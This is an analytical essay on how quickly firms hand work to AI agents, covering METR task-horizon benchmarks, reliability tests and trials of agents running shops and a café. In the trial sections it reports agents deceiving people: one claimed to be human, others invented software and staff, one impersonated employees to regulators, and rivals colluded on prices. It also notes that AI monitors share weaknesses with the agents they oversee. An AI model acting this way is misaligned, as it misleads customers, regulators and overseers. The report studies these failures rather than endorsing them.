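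Europe has a clearer example of an entrant forcing the change. In early 1997 most trading in futures on German government bonds took place on the floor of LIFFE, a London exchange where traders shouted their orders. DTB, a rival in Frankfurt, traded only on screens. By the end of 1998 DTB had almost the entire market, and LIFFE closed its floor in 2000. DTB benefited from lower costs and easier access from abroad as well as from speed.

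The handover in New York took three decades counting from 1976, but about four years counting from the 2005 rules. The two counts support opposite forecasts because the trading floor faced no serious threat for most of the earlier period.

Execution passed to machines, but people still chose the strategies and set the limits on risk. Those limits became more important after failures. In the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within minutes. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor note that the crash led to new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. Regulators also required brokers to screen orders automatically before they reach the market. In August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a brokerage, sent more than four million orders while trying to fill 212 from customers. Staff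 took 45 minutes to stop it, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The SEC later fined Knight for inadequate controls.

A circuit breaker halts trading for a few minutes, giving people time to react when fast errors cost the most. An automatic stop on claims payments would do the same for an insurer.

### What separated the fast cases from the slow ones

Four conditions favor a quick handover: the firm can measure its output, errors do little damage, inputs are already digital, and new firms can enter the market.

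| Case | Measurable output | Typical error | Inputs | Entry by new firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory motors | Yes, though the large gains needed a new layout | A stopped machine | Physical | Open, but new factories needed machines that few suppliers made |
| Telephone switching | Yes, in connection times and wrong numbers | A misdirected call | Spoken requests | Almost none after AT&T became a regulated monopoly |
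| Driverless cars | Only over hundreds of millions of miles | Possibly a death | Physical | Needs permits and a great deal of capital |
| Electronic trading | Yes, within seconds | Usually a small loss to the trader's own firm | Digital | Open to any licensed firm with software |

Telephone switching had measurable output and its errors did little harm, but 59 years still passed between the first dial exchange and the last. Those two conditions were therefore not enough to make the change fast. Factory owners took decades to reorganize despite facing many new competitors. New competitors seem to speed up reorganization only when they can buy everything they need, as electronic trading exchanges could and factory builders in 1900 could not. Feigenbaum and Gross mention faster cases, such as hybrid seed corn and antibiotics, which farmers and doctors could use without changing much else. AI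 that flags suspicious card payments similarly fits into a bank's existing work.

Four cases can't establish which condition matters most. They are also not a random sample. Economists studied the dynamo and the telephone switch because the delays were puzzling, and they gave less attention to technologies that firms absorbed in three years.

Within one insurer, some claims are easier to automate than others. Pet claims arrive as digital invoices, an overpayment costs perhaps a hundred dollars, and the company can check results within weeks. This is consistent with Allianz automatically handling almost half of its pet claims in Germany. A contested storm claim requires a roof inspection and sometimes a court case.

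### Whether AI can supply its own complements

Unlike electric motors, AI agents might be able to redesign the workplaces that adopt them. In a claims department, much of that work is reading, writing and programming. Agents could clean twenty years of records, turn a policy into rules that software can apply, and test the new workflow on old claims. A shortage of experienced people, like the shortage of architects and engineers that David describes, could also end sooner, because a software company can copy an agent that has reorganized one insurer and use it at a hundred others. Customers might have less to learn than telephone users did, because they can describe a burst pipe to an agent as they would to a person.

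Physical capital is also less of an obstacle, since an insurer, for example, has no boilers or shafts to write off. However, according to *The Dynamo & the Computer*, David argued that a firm's data and procedures never wear out, so the firm is never forced to replace them. A claims system from 1995 can run indefinitely, whereas an old steam engine eventually failed and forced the firm to decide whether to replace it. David (1989) warned that the analogy between electricity and information technology has many limitations if read very literally.

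Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the remaining obstacles lie outside the software. Besides the problem of unwritten knowledge, privacy rules and commercial caution limit how far firms can pool what their agents learn. Some knowledge also comes only from trying things on real customers, and societies restrict such experiments. In slides for a talk on the same thesis, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan recalls Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 remark that hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would outperform them within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades, and Narayanan says this doesn't seem to be because radiologists are better than AI at any identified skill. If he is right, AI can match workers' skills without replacing them.

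The disagreement is mainly about how much of a reorganization is work and how much is waiting. Suppose the insurer's reorganization takes five years, with three spent cleaning records, rewriting policies and building software, and two spent waiting for a regulator's approval and for verdicts on disputed claims. Agents that did the work ten times faster would cut the total from 60 months to about 28. If four of the five years were waiting, they would cut it only to about 49.

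A new insurer can skip most of the three years because it has no old workflow to change. DTB, which had no trading floor to close, took a market from a larger rival in under two years. But DTB's customers could see at once whether a screen gave them a better price. A new insurer must first get a license, and its customers find out how well it pays only when they make a claim. Its AI agents might settle thousands of storm claims before a court ruled on the first one.

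## Tests of how long and how reliably agents can work

An insurer can test its agents without waiting for a court, by giving them old claims whose outcomes it knows and counting how often they get the answer right. Researchers test agents in much the same way. METR's task horizon is the best known of these tests, and the AI Futures Project built its early forecasts on it.

### How METR measures a task horizon

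METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and times them as they do each task as quickly as they can. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that one very slow attempt doesn't distort much. METR then has each AI agent attempt every task six times. In January METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228, 31 of which take people eight hours or more.

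METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the next step, which is to fit a logistic curve to each agent's results. The curve gives the agent's predicted chance of success, *p*, on a task that takes a person time *t*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts an 80% success rate. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives a 50% horizon of about 55 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 20 minutes, which implies *b* is roughly 1.4.

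A horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists time horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. On the January tasks, they have doubled every 89 days since 2024. In April, Kokotajlo and Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated the current doubling time at 4 and 4.5 months respectively.

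### What the horizon leaves out

The newest values are the least certain. To place an agent on the curve, METR needs some tasks that the agent fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. Lee reports that its 12-hour estimate had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR now warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable. In March METR (2026) also estimated that correcting for noise in the human timings might cut the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut.

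The same proportional gain in task length can also be harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A doubling time measured partly over the easier range could mislead anyone who uses it to predict when AI will complete tasks that take weeks or months.

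METR's tasks are cleaner than most paid work, because they come with full instructions and a computer can score them. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists further differences that METR concedes: the tasks involve no other agents, few require careful use of a scarce resource, and few penalize mistakes. METR compares its human testers to a new hire or a freelancer, so a two-hour task might take an experienced employee much less time. Witkin goes too far in concluding that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, since successive models have handled longer and longer software tasks under similar conditions. But an insurer can't use those results to calculate how long a claims task AI could complete.

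On November 20 METR tried to close part of this gap. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn in the title that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

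### Why the rare failures matter more

An agent that succeeds half the time can be valuable if a person checks its work and discards the failures. Without that check, every failure reaches a customer. Even on tasks at its 80% horizon, an agent fails one time in five. According to an estimate printed with Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, unsupervised commercial use requires 95% to 99.9% reliability, depending on the field.

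METR publishes no 99% horizon. In another January note, METR (2026) says that to measure one it would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length. An insurer would need the same number of correct pet claims in a row to show an error rate below 1%. Even with that many tasks, if 2% were faulty and impossible to complete, no agent could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

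Reading the 99% point off the fitted curve doesn't solve the problem, because different curves fit the middle of the data about equally well. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, asked in 2025 whether agents have a half-life, meaning a constant chance of failing in each minute of work. The table applies that curve and METR's to Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

| Required success rate | Horizon on the logistic curve | Horizon with a constant failure rate |
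|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55 minutes | 55 minutes |
| 80% | 20 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 99% | 1.9 minutes | 48 seconds |
| 99.9% | 21 seconds | 5 seconds |

The two curves nearly agree at 80% but differ more than fourfold at 99.9%. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared the same two curve shapes on mathematics problems and found that they ranked models alike and gave horizons of similar size. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that horizon curves can't show how the risk of failure changes during a task, and that only repeated runs can. It cites a preprint by Pranay Mahendrakar, who contends that the 50% trend barely depends on which account of failure is right, but that every forecast about high reliability depends on it.

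METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. If so, a firm that needs 99% success instead of 80% waits about 3.4 more doublings on the logistic curve, or a little over a year at four months per doubling.

### Compounding errors and their correction

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 100 steps without an error about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. This calculation assumes that any error spoils the result, that nobody corrects errors along the way, and that each step has the same chance of error regardless of what happened before.

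Correcting errors can greatly change an agent's chance of completing a file without a mistake. A claims agent that mistypes a policy number, for example, gets no match and tries again. Suppose a check after every step catches nine errors in ten and the agent then redoes the step correctly. The error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of an error-free file rises from 37% to 90%. But if the check also spoils one correct step in 200, the chance is only 55%. *The Ineliminable Anchor* reports that asking models to reconsider can spoil correct answers, and recommends that evaluators count spoiled answers as well as repaired ones.

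Errors can also bunch together. If the same 1% average error rate came entirely from a tenth of the files, where the agent got one step in ten wrong, about 90% of files would have no errors. But one mistake can also lead to more. *The Ineliminable Anchor* describes experiments in which earlier errors raised the later error rate of models that answered without reasoning first, while the accuracy of Qwen3, which did reason first, stayed fairly stable over 100 turns. Ord argued in February 2026 that an agent's risk of failure falls as a task goes on.

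METR's horizon already reflects any recovery from errors that an agent manages during a run, so applying a per-step error rate to it counts the errors twice. The horizon is less informative about mistakes that an agent can't undo. If an agent wrongly tells a family that their insurer won't pay for their house, correcting the file later doesn't make up for the weeks they spent without money for repairs.

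### Tests of consistency

*τ-bench* (Yao et al., 2024) tests agents as customer service staff for an airline or a shop, with another model playing the customer. It measures how often an agent completes the same task in every one of several attempts. The best agent, built on GPT-4o, completed about 61% of the shop's tasks in a single attempt but fewer than 25% in all eight of eight attempts, so a manager who saw one successful demonstration could easily have overestimated its reliability.

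Even so, 25% is far above the roughly 2% (0.61⁸) that independent failures would produce. The agent handled some kinds of request almost every time and others almost never. METR found the same pattern in GPT-5, which always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

If an insurer can tell in advance which claims its agent always gets right, it can stop reviewing those and assign its reviewers to the rest, even if the agent's average score is poor. Average scores don't measure how predictable an agent's failures are.

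*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into predictability, consistency across repeated runs, robustness when conditions change, and safety, which covers how bad the failures are. It tested 14 models and found that large gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. This finding supports the case for slow adoption in *AI as Normal Technology*, which two of the paper's contributors, Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, also wrote. The tests predate the models of the second half of 2026.

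### Tests built on paid and office work

Three tests ask agents for the kind of work that firms pay for, and their results differ enormously.

*GDPval*, which OpenAI published in September 2025, covers 44 occupations in the industries that contribute most to American output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks from their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other experts compared the AI's work with a professional's, without knowing which was which. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. In March 2026 OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4.

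*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti, Menghini and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects, including architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. The typical project took a freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. Evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work in place of the freelancer's. Manus, the best agent when the benchmark launched, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) reports that the failure rate on remote freelance projects was still above 95% in April, though stronger models have appeared since.

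*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) simulates a software company, with internal websites and a chat system where other AI models play the staff. Agents receive 175 tasks in areas such as programming, finance and personnel. The best agent in the original test completed 24%, and in 2025 an agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro completed about 30%. The test has no measured human score for comparison.

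The gap between 83% and under 5% comes largely from differences in the tasks. In GDPval, the agent receives the files and a clear request, and produces one document or spreadsheet. A freelance project may need several linked files in specialist formats, and a client rejects the whole job if one of them won't open. For the insurer, a GDPval task is like drafting a letter about a claim, while a freelance project is like delivering the finished plans for a rebuilt house.

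A win rate of 83% also does not measure how bad the other 17% are. Experts who examined the tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to a professional classed about 3% of the failures as catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud. GPT-5 lost about six comparisons in ten, so nearly 2% of all its tasks ended in catastrophic failure. An insurer settling 10,000 claims a day could not accept that rate without a reviewer.

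These tests consist of separate tasks, while other trials have agents run a small business for weeks or months. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that OpenAI's and Google's records of their own research work show far shorter horizons than METR's chart.

### What threshold a function needs

Much of an insurer's work doesn't require an agent with a long time horizon. METR points out that 1,000 one-hour problems are not a 1,000-hour task, because different people could do them at the same time. Settling 1,000 pet claims is likewise a short task done many times. It requires high reliability over a few minutes' work, while contesting a storm claim requires an agent that can follow one case for a year. An agent could meet one of these requirements years before the other.

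The earlier rule for dropping a reviewer also gives the reliability that a function needs. With the same reviewer, who costs $6 a claim, catches 60% of wrong claims and spoils 0.2% of right ones, the insurer saves money by ending review once its agents reach these success rates:

| Cost to the insurer of a wrong claim | Success rate needed |
|---|---|
| $50 | 80% |
| $100 | 90% |
| $1,000 | 98.7% |
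| $50,000 | 99.6% |

The requirement never exceeds 99.7%, the point where this reviewer starts to do more harm than good. An insurer with very large losses at stake might then need a better reviewer rather than none.

The agent must also be cheap enough. In July METR proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. It tested six models on a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, where people spend roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports horizons between $0 and $3,300. Agents were better value than people on small budgets but not on larger ones, although METR calls the human cost very uncertain.

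Nobody has a good way to choose the threshold for whole jobs. In the AI Futures Project's April update, Kokotajlo cut his median estimate of the 80% horizon needed for an automated coder from three years to one. He based the cut on how impressive he found Opus 4.6, not on a measurement of what the job requires. The cut removes about 1.6 doublings (log₂ 3). At his doubling time of four months, that brings the date forward by about six months, roughly a third of the year and a half his forecast moved in that update.

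The next table shows how far the date would move if the required task length were something other than one working year. It uses the task lengths in *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which counts a working week as 40 hours, a month as 167 and a year as 2,000.

| Required 80% horizon | If horizons double every 4 months | If they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 23 months earlier | 40 months earlier |
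| One month | 14 months earlier | 25 months earlier |
| Three years | 6 months later | 11 months later |
| Ten years | 13 months later | 23 months later |

Two people who accept the same data and a seven-month doubling time could thus reach dates more than five years apart. The table also assumes steady exponential growth. In August, Eli Lifland and colleagues wrote that it is unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does, and that people disagree strongly about how far growth will speed up. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, and were surprised that horizons, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates. Their personal forecasts still vary widely, with Kokotajlo's median at November 2027 and Lifland's at January 2030. Lifland's 80% interval ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

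### A sharp threshold or a ragged frontier

If agents became good at everything at about the same time, firms could go from needing most of their staff to needing very few within a year or two. METR's curve gives some support for sudden change on any single kind of task. With the slope of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's curve, an agent's success rate on tasks of a given length would rise from 5% to 95% in about two years if time horizons double every four months, and in about three and a half years if they double every seven.

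*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens and colleagues, 2026), which MIT FutureTech announced in April, disputes this picture. It uses more than 17,000 ratings by workers of AI output on over 3,000 text-based job tasks. AI succeeded about half the time on three-to-four-hour tasks in mid-2024 and about 65% of the time in the third quarter of 2025. The paper finds that success rates rose broadly across tasks of many lengths. If the trend continues, it projects rates of 80% to 95% on most text-based tasks by 2029 and near-perfect results several years after that. On this evidence firms would get plenty of warning, though agents would take longest to become reliable enough for a firm to stop checking them. Part of the disagreement may come from the workers' standard, since they rated whether output was minimally sufficient, which is easier to meet than METR's automatic tests.

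The differences between kinds of work look larger than either account of timing suggests. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the measure to areas such as driving and using a computer. METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and expects horizons across all paid tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A hundredfold difference is 6.6 doublings, which would take a little over two years if horizons double every four months and almost four years if they double every seven. METR's November results on judgment also suggest large differences between kinds of work.

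The tests therefore support a ragged frontier, on which agents become good enough at different tasks in different years. Software and document drafting come early, and work with slow or disputed feedback comes late. Even within pet claims, an insurer would start with the invoices its agents always read correctly. But the firm itself may not change gradually, because one difficult step can hold up all the others.

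## Trials in which agents run a business or a long project

A firm has to get every step of its work done, including the steps that agents do badly. Some researchers have therefore given agents a whole business or project to run, to see what goes wrong. The best-known trial began in early 2025 in Anthropic's San Francisco office.

### Project Vend

Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop for Anthropic's staff. The shop had a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, which they nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Andon Labs employees restocked the shelves and, without the agent's knowledge, acted as its wholesaler.

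Claudius lost money. It was good at finding suppliers, and quickly found two for a Dutch chocolate milk, but it set prices badly. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It quoted prices for tungsten cubes without checking what they cost, and sold them at a loss. It gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount even though they were nearly all of its customers. After one of them pointed this out, it announced an end to discount codes, then brought them back within days. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist, and for part of two days it claimed to be a person. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius, but that many of the failures could probably be fixed.

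Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase that used the newer models Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5. Claudius also got a customer database, a web browser and a stock list that showed what each item had cost. The shop expanded to New York and London and largely stopped having loss-making weeks. Anthropic says one of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to research the price and delivery time before answering a request, which made its prices higher and its promises more realistic.

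The shop went from steady losses to mostly profitable weeks in less than a year. It is unclear how much of that came from better models, because the tools, procedures and instructions also changed, and some customers had grown tired of pressing for discounts. The procedures and databases are small-scale organizational complementarities. Anthropic and Andon Labs could add them within months, partly because the business had no old systems and its owners were AI engineers.

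Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, a second agent named Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and ruled on requests to treat customers leniently. It approved about eight requests for every one it refused. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic thinks the shop may have made money in spite of Cash, which ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses. This supports the warning from Pistillo and colleagues that AI monitors may share blind spots with the agents they oversee. A third agent, which designed and ordered T-shirts and other merchandise, helped more than Cash did, and Anthropic credits the clear division of work.

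People still delivered goods, stacked shelves and, because Claudius could not pay suppliers, approved every purchase. They also caught legal mistakes. Claudius and Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead until an employee told them that a 1958 American law forbids it. Claudius also tried to hire a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, by Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, reports that when Anthropic let *Wall Street Journal* reporters run the same tests, they talked the agent into giving all its products away.

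### One promotion and seven machines

Andon Labs put similar machines in other offices. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven of them, which six AI models had helped to run. Together the machines had sold a little over $14,000 of goods. None had made a meaningful profit, although Andon Labs' staff regularly stepped in.

One agent launched a "happy hour" in which everything cost $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. It then sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 and let him pay the $1,000 out of that credit. Andon Labs puts the loss at $49,000, 3.5 times the total sales of all seven machines. When asked whether the promotion made financial sense, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and canceled the orders.

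Andon Labs' customers worked at AI companies and tried to trick the agents, often several times a day at each site, which ordinary shoppers rarely do. The trials therefore exaggerate the trouble an agent would have running a snack machine elsewhere. They may be a fairer test of an agent running an insurer, since some claimants lie for money.

The agents also invented things to satisfy customers. One, built on GPT-5, described nonexistent software for filling Amazon shopping carts, and kept insisting that it existed when an Andon Labs founder challenged it. Another made up a four-person pricing team and named its members. A human reviewer stopped an agent from emailing the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to license algorithms for a customer who claimed to have $1 million to spend.

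Slow human responses caused a different problem. When Andon Labs' staff took more than half an hour to respond about refunds, the agent acting as chief executive filled its records with messages about a "nuclear" payment crisis and created meaningless tasks. Such a reaction to an ordinary delay would give a firm another reason either to remove people from the process or to keep that agent out of it.

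### Vending-Bench

Real shops change too much for a fair comparison between models, so Andon Labs also runs a simulation. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) introduced the original version, in which an agent manages a vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each task is simple, but a run takes more than 20 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Results varied widely between runs.

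Epoch AI explains that the second version lasts a simulated year and adds hostile suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the money the agent has at the end, averaged over five runs. Because the rules are the same for every model, the scores are a better way to compare models than Claudius's profits were. But five runs are few when results vary so much. If a model's runs typically differ from their average by $3,000, the five-run average has a standard error of $3,000/√5, or about $1,300. Chance could then easily explain a $1,000 difference between two such models.

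*AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) describes a test in which Andon Labs also made agents compete. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival vending machines and could email one another under pseudonyms. They began to coordinate prices once they learned they would be competing. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a price floor and soon undercut it. Claude Opus 5 did best, with an average of $11,182 at the end of the simulated year.

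Unlike the pricing agents that Hadfield and Koh describe, these agents failed to keep prices high, because at least one broke the agreement. So a slow insurer could not count on its rivals' agents to keep premiums high while it adapted.

### A shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

In April 2026 Andon Labs moved from office machines to a shop in San Francisco, Andon Market. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave $100,000 and a credit card to Luna, an agent that runs on Claude. Luna manages the shop and its two human employees. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reports that Luna also decides what to sell and how much to charge.

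Luna interviewed job applicants, sometimes without telling them it was an AI. It also found painters online, instructed them by phone and paid them. But it ordered too many kinds of scented candle and scheduled too few staff for the weekend rush. *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, an article on the Ukrainian site bzh.life that relays Bloomberg's reporting, puts the shop's early losses at about $13,000. Luna estimated that the shop needed to take in about $500 a day to break even. If that means sales, it comes to roughly $15,000 a month. Rent would use half, leaving the rest for stock and two employees, so the estimate looks too low.

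Luna's forecast was also too optimistic. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Luna expected a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Five months after the opening, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) summarized a local reporter's account of a shop that had no customers and was losing money fast. One visit can't establish how the shop usually does, but the account fits the founders' expectation better than Luna's.

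The café in Stockholm opened in mid-April under Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini. It sold 44,000 Swedish kronor of food and drink in two weeks, or about $330 a day, which PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* treats as a success. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) is less positive, reporting that by early May the café had taken more than $5,700 but had less than $5,000 of its original budget left. Some of that budget will have gone on one-off opening costs, so the café's regular losses were probably smaller than the fall suggests.

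The AI agent Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, though staff warned that they would probably explode. Willison (2026), quoting Andon Labs, reports that it also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put its strangest purchases on a shelf they named the "Hall of Shame". More seriously, PYMNTS reports that Mona impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators. An insurer whose agent did the same could lose its license.

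It is hard to tell how much these agents decide alone. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune (2026) that agents now run real businesses "without a single human decision-maker". Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's voice, describes dozens of decisions a day, most made without human input, and says that Luna takes strategic questions and broken tools to a human "Board". An agent's own account is weak evidence, because other agents have invented a pricing team that did not exist.

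The shop's employees legally work for Andon Labs, which handles personnel matters and arranges their pay when Luna cancels a shift. In August, Luna chose to fire one of them. As the legal employer, Andon Labs could presumably have refused to carry out the dismissal, so its staff kept a veto over Luna, which is more than nominal if they are willing to use it. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*, sees no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing Andon Labs.

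### Long projects in software and research

Software projects don't involve the deliveries and shelf-stacking that people had to do in the shops. CRUX, a group of 17 researchers that includes Kapoor and colleagues, tests agents on long, messy tasks outside the laboratory. For its first experiment, CRUX had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent had to sign the app, post a privacy policy, complete Apple's forms and pass Apple's review.

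The agent succeeded after two errors. It forgot where it had stored the right login details, and it made up a phone number for the review. One error required a person to step in. The whole process cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost only $25, and nearly all the rest paid for the agent to keep checking the app's status while it waited.

Larger projects have had mixed results. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic spent about $20,000 on agents that wrote a C compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. It could compile the core of the Linux operating system and passed a large share of the standard tests. Hundreds of agents at the coding company Cursor wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser in a week. The browser could display simple websites but was far from ready for the public. One likely reason for the difference is that the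 compiler agents could see from standard tests exactly what they had got wrong, and agents are good at working through such feedback.

Research has less of this feedback, and agents' judgment has been the weak point. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) reported that agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering for two research questions from unpublished papers, but the papers' human authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they match Anthropic's account of its own staff, in which Claude handles well-specified experiments far better than it chooses goals. They are also evidence against the idea that OpenBrain's researchers in *AI 2027* would soon have nothing left to add.

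### An AI as chief executive

Other companies have tried giving AI the top job first. NetDragon Websoft, a Chinese gaming company, gave the title of rotating chief executive to Tang Yu, an AI-powered virtual executive. The title doesn't show which decisions the AI has taken over. A list of occasions when the AI overruled a human manager and the company followed it would be better evidence. PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026) concludes that past attempts at an AI chief executive fell short.

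PYMNTS also describes a more ambitious plan by Skyfall AI, a start-up whose founders had sold an earlier AI company to Microsoft. In July 2026 Skyfall announced that it would buy a small online business for up to $1 million and have its AI control pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations. People would sign the purchase documents, set up the bank accounts and file taxes. That would put the business at the stage where AI decides and people hold nominal roles. Skyfall aims to double revenue within six months, a period that would end in January 2027 at the earliest, and has promised to publish any failures.

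Revenue is a poor target for this test, because an agent can raise it by selling goods below cost, as Claudius did with tungsten cubes. Profit would be harder to inflate. Skyfall would also need a comparison, such as a similar business under a human manager, to show that the AI caused any growth.

### Subsidies, rivals and hidden help

The owners of these businesses cover costs that an ordinary firm would have to pay from its own revenue. Five weeks' salary for an engineer on $150,000 a year equals the total that Andon Labs' seven machines had taken in. Andon Market's lease will cost $270,000 over three years, 2.7 times the budget Luna received. An ordinary owner would close a shop that kept losing money, but Andon Labs' founders told Observer they weren't aiming for retail margins. They want to learn what agents can't yet do.

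The trials therefore provide little evidence about competitive pressure. Andon Market and the café have real rivals, but the AI manager stays even if the business loses to them. The trials also don't show that agents have crossed a capability threshold, since the owners handed over the work knowing that the agents might fail. They are examples of strategic choice, and they show that a determined owner can hand over nearly all of a small firm's daily decisions years before this makes commercial sense.

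Kapoor and colleagues recommend that testers state in advance how much help people may give, and publish the agents' logs. In many such tests people help on purpose, to find out what an agent can do at its best. An insurer that copied the set-up without the helpers should expect worse results.

Each trial is also a single case, and one success rules out only failure rates above 95%, at 95% confidence, by the formula that gave the number of driverless miles. A failure that recurs across trials is more informative. Andon Labs found that all its agents tried very hard to please customers, often at the expense of the business, and Anthropic saw the same in both phases of its own shop. With better tools, the agents quickly improved at finding suppliers and carrying out sales, but they still had difficulty resisting persuasive customers.

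In September Andon Labs announced that it was opening its platform to others. Owners who risk their own money would have a reason to close failing businesses, so the number that survived a year would be better evidence than the results of any single shop.

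## What AI companies report about their own handover

AI companies are the first large firms to use agents for much of their own work with their own money at stake. By August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) puts the company's revenue for the first nine months of the year at $33.2 billion.

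Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research gathered what these companies had published by November 2026 and sorted it into execution, review and decision. They found that the companies had handed over nearly all execution, were quickly handing over review, and had handed over decisions the least. *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) had defined the handover more narrowly, as people giving up significant decision-making power. By that definition, the handover has barely begun.

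### Execution: code and experiments

Claude's share of the code that Anthropic merges into its software rose from over 80% in May 2026 to 90% in September and above 90% by November. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* takes the September figure from the company's filing for its stock market listing. The share can't rise much further, so it will soon stop being useful as a measure.

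According to Mint, the average Anthropic engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has modeled what such a rise implies for the speed of research. If AI sped up only the coding, Amdahl's law would allow a 45-fold rise only if the rest of an engineer's work, such as deciding what to build, took at most 1/45 of the day, or about 11 minutes in eight hours.

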